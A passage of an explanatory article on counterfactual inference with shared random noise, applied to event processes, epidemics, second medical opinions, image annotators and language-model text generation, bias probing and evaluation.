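One alternative to thinning draws a random amount for each event, and the event occurs when the accumulated intensity reaches that amount. If the intensity falls, it takes longer to accumulate, so every event comes later, but none is removed.

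If an intervention halves a constant rate of 2 events per hour over a ten-hour period, then under thinning, events at hours 3 and 8 each have a 50% chance of disappearing. Under the meter, the event at hour 3 moves to hour 6, and the event at hour 8 moves to hour 16, after the period has ended. Both models leave about ten events on average, but they differ in which events the intervention would have prevented.

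Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez write that their counterfactual thinning probability "does not suffer from non-identifiability issues". This is true if one assumes that events arise by thinning, but monotonicity gives no reason to prefer thinning to the meter. Großmann and colleagues argue that the choice should reflect the physical process. In their model of an epidemic among 20 people who never recover, a less infectious virus spread along the same chains more slowly, as the meter predicts. Adding contacts opened new routes, which is closer to thinning, where events appear or disappear. On this view, thinning suits the Ebola experiment's contact restrictions better than its vaccines, which lower the infection rate. But the difference is smaller for Ebola than in their model, because a delayed transmission never happens if the infected person recovers or dies first.

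They also object that the random assignment of parents in the Hawkes algorithm adds randomness "in an unprincipled way". The assignment follows from the family model, which gives each possible parent its correct probability, but that model is a choice, and it applies monotonicity to each family separately. Suppose an intervention doubles the rate of spontaneous messages in the group chat and halves the rate of replies, and both earlier messages survive. The total intensity at noon rises from 2 to at least 2.5, so applying monotonicity to the total would keep the noon message for certain. The Hawkes algorithm removes it with probability 25%, because it is a reply with probability 50% and half of all replies disappear.

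Others have nevertheless built on the method, mainly in medicine. According to Großmann and colleagues, Hızlı and co-workers extended it in 2023 to sequences of treatments and outcomes. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Treatment Policies Based on Temporal Point Process*, Jing, Yang and Li use it to ask what would have happened if doctors had given a treatment earlier or later, or chosen another type.

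### When a lower risk could still cause an infection

Monotonicity can fail when an intervention changes the circumstances of an event as well as its probability. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a patient who has a close-contact appointment with an infectious health worker. Under another policy, a different infectious worker would have been on duty. The modeller has to decide whether the two appointments count as the same event, with the same noise, because no software can make that choice automatically.

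If the noise belongs to the appointment, monotonicity holds. Suppose the new policy also introduces masks and cuts the risk of infection from 20% to 10%. A patient who escaped infection under the old policy would also have escaped it under the new one. If the noise belongs to the pair of people, it is drawn again for the new worker, and the same patient would have had a 10% chance of infection. The second view is more plausible if workers differ in ways the model leaves out, such as how much virus they shed. Buffalo and colleagues conclude that on this view there is no valid counterfactual for the individual patient, only an average over many.

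Preventing one event can also make others more likely. A message that answers everyone's question ends the discussion, so without it the chat might have gone on longer. The linear Hawkes process can't represent this, because its events can only raise the intensity. *Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction* (2026) points out that such inhibiting effects are common in real systems. Similarly, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues note in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) that a purely beneficial measure such as a vaccine can occasionally increase the total burden of disease in an epidemic, though simulations with mismatched random numbers exaggerate how often this happens. Someone who escapes infection in the first week may catch the disease in the fifth, when they have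 more contacts to pass it on to.

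## Can such an answer be checked?

Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez could not test their Ebola predictions, because nobody can run the same outbreak twice. Gomez Rodriguez's group has also studied two settings where predictions are easier to check. In one, two doctors can read the same scan, so researchers can compare the predicted second opinion with the real one. In the other, a language model picks its words using random numbers from a computer, and its designer can record those numbers.

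### What a second doctor would have said

A hospital can't ask five doctors about every patient. In *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) propose a system that uses one expert's opinion on a case to infer what the others would have said. Staff could then seek a second opinion only where it is likely to differ from the first. To learn this, an ordinary classifier would need many cases assessed by both doctors in every pair, and 100 doctors make 4,950 pairs.

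Suppose doctor A has diagnosed a concussion as severe. There are two ways to ask about doctor B:

- Both doctors examined the patient, but we have seen only A's diagnosis. What did B say?
- Only A examined the patient. What would B have said?

The first question is about an ordinary conditional probability and the second is counterfactual. The answers can differ if the doctors talk to each other, since B might have deferred to A. If they don't, each doctor's diagnosis is the same whoever else examines the patient. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property set invariance. Write f_h(x, Z, u) for the label that expert h gives when the experts in the set Z assess a case with recorded features x and noise u. Set invariance means that

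f_h(x, Z, u) = f_h(x, Z′, u) for any two sets Z and Z′ that contain h.

The two questions then have the same answer, for the following reasons:

1. If A alone says "severe", the noise must be one of the values that lead A to say "severe".
2. If both doctors assess the patient, exactly the same noise values lead A to say "severe". A's diagnosis is therefore equally informative about the noise in both situations.
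3. For any given noise value, B's diagnosis is also the same in both situations.

The probability that B would have said "mild" therefore equals the proportion B calls mild among similar cases that both doctors assess and A calls severe. Researchers can collect such cases, hide B's diagnoses, predict them and count the errors. The earlier example of the two drugs can't be tested this way.

### Which experts share noise

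The equality makes a model testable once it has been built. To build one, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first fit a separate model of each expert's label probabilities, then sort the experts into groups. Each expert's label comes from the Gumbel-Max formula with that expert's own probabilities. Experts in the same group share one set of noise values, which is independent of the noise in other groups.

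A single pair of conflicting labels can show that two experts don't share noise. In an invented example, doctor A recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for patients with certain features, and doctor B with probabilities (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Surgery is the only option that B recommends with a higher probability than A does. By counterfactual stability, if the two share noise, B recommends surgery whenever A does. One patient for whom A recommends surgery and B recommends radiation would therefore rule out shared noise, provided that the estimated probabilities are right.

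If A recommends radiation, stability alone allows B's chance of agreeing to be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.83. The Gumbel noise sets it at 0.82, compared with 0.25 if we didn't know A's opinion. Anyone with enough cases judged by both A and B can check the 0.82 by counting how often B agrees, whereas in the earlier applications such a figure was purely an assumption.

More than one grouping may be free of conflicts, because expert A may be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C conflict. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez draw a graph that links two experts if they have labelled at least one case in common and never conflicted. Every group must be a clique, meaning that all its members are linked to one another. Each link has a weight, which is negative if assuming shared noise makes predictions of one expert's labels from the other's more accurate. The best grouping has the lowest total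 weight within its groups.

This is the clique partitioning problem, which is NP-hard, so they use a greedy algorithm. It starts a group with a random expert and keeps adding the compatible expert whose links to the group have the lowest total weight. When that total would be positive, or no compatible expert is left, it closes the group and starts another. They run it several times from random starts and keep the best result. In simulations with 48 experts in five groups, the algorithm recovered the groups almost perfectly when more than 30% of the pairs that still looked compatible really shared a group.

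### The test on image annotators

The test on real data used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 everyday images, each sorted into one of ten classes by about 50 people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez dropped the roughly 35% of images on which everyone agreed, and annotators with too few labels. That left 114 annotators, 1,257 training images and 303 test images. The algorithm found 352 conflicts in the training data and formed 15 groups, seven of which contained only one person.

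For each test image, they revealed one annotator's label and predicted the others'. One baseline ignored the revealed label and used only the individual model of the annotator whose label was being predicted. The other combined that model with a second one, which learned how the annotator's labels relate to other people's. The table shows the percentage of labels each method predicted correctly.

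| Method | All pairs | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Max model | 66.8 | 79.9 | 45.1 |
| Individual model only | 48.9 | 51.3 | 45.1 |
| Individual model plus revealed label | 62.0 | 66.0 | 55.2 |

The Gumbel-Max model's advantage comes entirely from pairs in the same group. Across groups it scores exactly as well as the individual model, because it treats the noise as independent, so a label from someone in another group doesn't change its prediction. Such a label is in fact informative, as the 55.2% shows. A blurred frog that looks like a cat can fool people in any group, and the features the model extracts from the image may not capture the resemblance.

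The figures imply that about 62% of the test pairs were in the same group. Using the Gumbel-Max model for those pairs and the second baseline for the rest would have given an accuracy of about 70.6%.

These predictions are about held-out images, so they are evidence for the grouping. They are weaker evidence for the Gumbel noise, because the experiment scored only the most likely label, not the probabilities, and did not try any other kind of shared noise. The individual models were also wrong more than half the time. Some of what the model treats as shared noise is probably the content of the picture, which a better image classifier would capture.

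The annotators suited the theory well because they worked alone, presumably received their images at random, and supplied dozens of labels per image. Doctors, by contrast, often read a colleague's notes before giving a second opinion, which violates set invariance. Hard cases also tend to go to particular specialists, which violates the assumption that the choice of expert doesn't depend on the case. A hospital could avoid both problems by having several doctors read a random sample of scans without conferring. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the method on only one real dataset and left studies with doctors to future work. Even a correct prediction of the second doctor's diagnosis would not show whether the patient would have done better under that doctor's care.

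### A language model with its noise on record

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one at random. If a user changes one word of a finished answer and asks the model to continue from there, the sampler draws new random numbers. The new text differs from the old partly because of the changed word and partly by chance.

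Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) remove chance from the answer in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Their sampler is a Gumbel-Max model that stores the state of the random number generator at each step. After the change, the network computes new probabilities, and the sampler applies the original noise to them. The noise doesn't have to be inferred, so the result is a single text that anyone with the stored states can reproduce.

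Here the designer decides how the sampler works, so the Gumbel-Max model is not a guess about nature. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already follows this model. Other samplers with the same token probabilities would give different counterfactuals, so the counterfactuals remain non-identifiable for anyone who sees only the language model's outputs.

In one example, a model had written a story about a sea captain called Lyra who finds a treasure island and loses everything. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve. The story diverged after a few words with new noise, while reusing the old noise kept the next sentence the same, but the captain was eventually reunited with a lost love. The name has no obvious bearing on the plot, but changing it shifted the probabilities enough to change one word, which then affected the words after it.

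They also ran a larger test on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, two small models from 2024. They took answers to 2,000 user questions, replaced one random token in the first or second half of each, and regenerated the rest with either the old noise or new noise. They then measured the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. For both models, the distance was lower with the old noise. Reusing the noise also lowered it with a sampler that does not guarantee counterfactual stability, but by less.

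An extra word early in the new text can also misalign the old noise, so that the noise that picked the 50th token now applies at a different point in the sentence. Buffalo and colleagues describe a related problem in epidemic simulators that draw all their random numbers from one stream, where one extra infection changes the numbers that every later event receives. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) ties each random number to the run and the step, so two runs share their noise exactly, but the benefit shrinks once their contexts diverge.

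### Invented people and edited models

Chatzi and colleagues used the method to look for bias. They had the two models invent census records, and got 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. In the Llama records, men and women had the same median income. Yet most of the men would have earned the same or less had they been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more had they been men. In the Ministral records, Asian Americans would have had less education had they belonged to another race, and Native Americans would have had more.

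These results describe the associations in two small models, not the labour market. Estimating the average effect of changing a person's sex doesn't require shared noise, since enough fresh records would also show it. Shared noise also allows a comparison for each invented person, which makes it possible to count how many incomes would not have changed, but these comparisons depend on the sampler.

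Often nobody has stored the noise, so Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer it from the text. Their procedure is essentially Oberst and Sontag's faster method, applied to each token. Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so the result is a range of possible counterfactuals. They justify the Gumbel model partly by its long use in research on human choice.

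They wanted to know whether edits to a model have side effects. One edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Some test sentences began with the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, which rarely concern the Louvre. The edited model's counterfactuals still differed from these originals by 10–15% in edit distance, even though this was among the most precise edits they tried. For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome.

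Text written by a person does not come from a sampler, so there is no sampler noise to recover. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise from a student's essay as if a language model had written it, then reuse that noise to generate a better version that stays close to the original. They can adjust the strength of the noise to control the similarity. Teachers judged the results more similar to the students' own work than the results of other methods. This makes the tool useful for feedback, but it gives no reason to believe that the student would have written the improved essay.

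### Comparing models under the same noise

Shared noise can also make comparisons between models fairer. If two identical models take the same test with separate random numbers, one may score higher by luck. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives both models the same noise, so identical models always give identical answers. The two models are then like two annotators in the same group.

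On tests with right and wrong answers, the expected difference in scores is the same with shared or separate noise. Only its variance changes:

variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the two scores under shared noise

If the models tend to be right on the same questions under the same noise, the covariance is positive and evaluators need fewer samples. On college computer science questions, estimating the difference in accuracy between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to within about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and its compressed version, and disappeared for very different ones.

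But the noise should differ between questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that using a single seed for a whole multiple-choice test pushes a model's answers towards the same letters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of each letter varied between runs 11.8 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.03 times for independent draws.

When a judge picks the better of two answers, shared noise can change the ranking of the models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions, each with one good and one bad answer. A model wins if it gives the good answer and the other gives the bad one.

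| Model | Chance of good answer, question 1 | Chance of good answer, question 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 1 ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. The second ranking looks more sensible, because model 1 has the highest average chance of a good answer, 0.70. The win rate counts wins but ignores losses. In this example, evaluators could fix the ranking without shared noise by subtracting losses from wins. Lucky wins and lucky losses would then cancel out, and model 1 would come first with either kind of noise.

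They also compared six Llama models on 500 user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, the uncompressed model alone ranked first, with a win rate of 0.367 against 0.356 for the compressed version. No human judges took part, so the experiment can't show which ranking is closer to users' preferences.

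### The same token with another meaning

The same token can mean different things in the original and counterfactual scenes. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model playing an adventure game. It meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then consider what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise from the first choice makes the model more likely to pick option 2 and face the lion, even though hiding from the bear suggested caution.

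Their method first infers the counterfactual meaning of an action, such as "cautious", and then picks an action that fits it. They compared it with Ravfogel and colleagues' token-level method on 250 short biographies, after altering GPT-2 XL to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and 4% with theirs. In a second test, on Reddit comments, they replaced one word of the prompt. The main emotion changed in 32% of cases with the token-level method and 2% with theirs.

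The method selects texts that match the inferred meaning, so a large improvement on this measure is not surprising. It also addresses a different question from the token-level method. If the altered model would have turned a male surgeon into a female nurse under the same noise, that change is a finding about the model, and a method that favours the original profession could hide it. The token-level method is the right one for finding out what this program would have written, and anyone with the stored noise can check the answer by running the program. Meaning matters more for finding out what a cautious agent would have done, but someone has to choose the categories and a causal model for them, and stored noise cannot confirm that choice.
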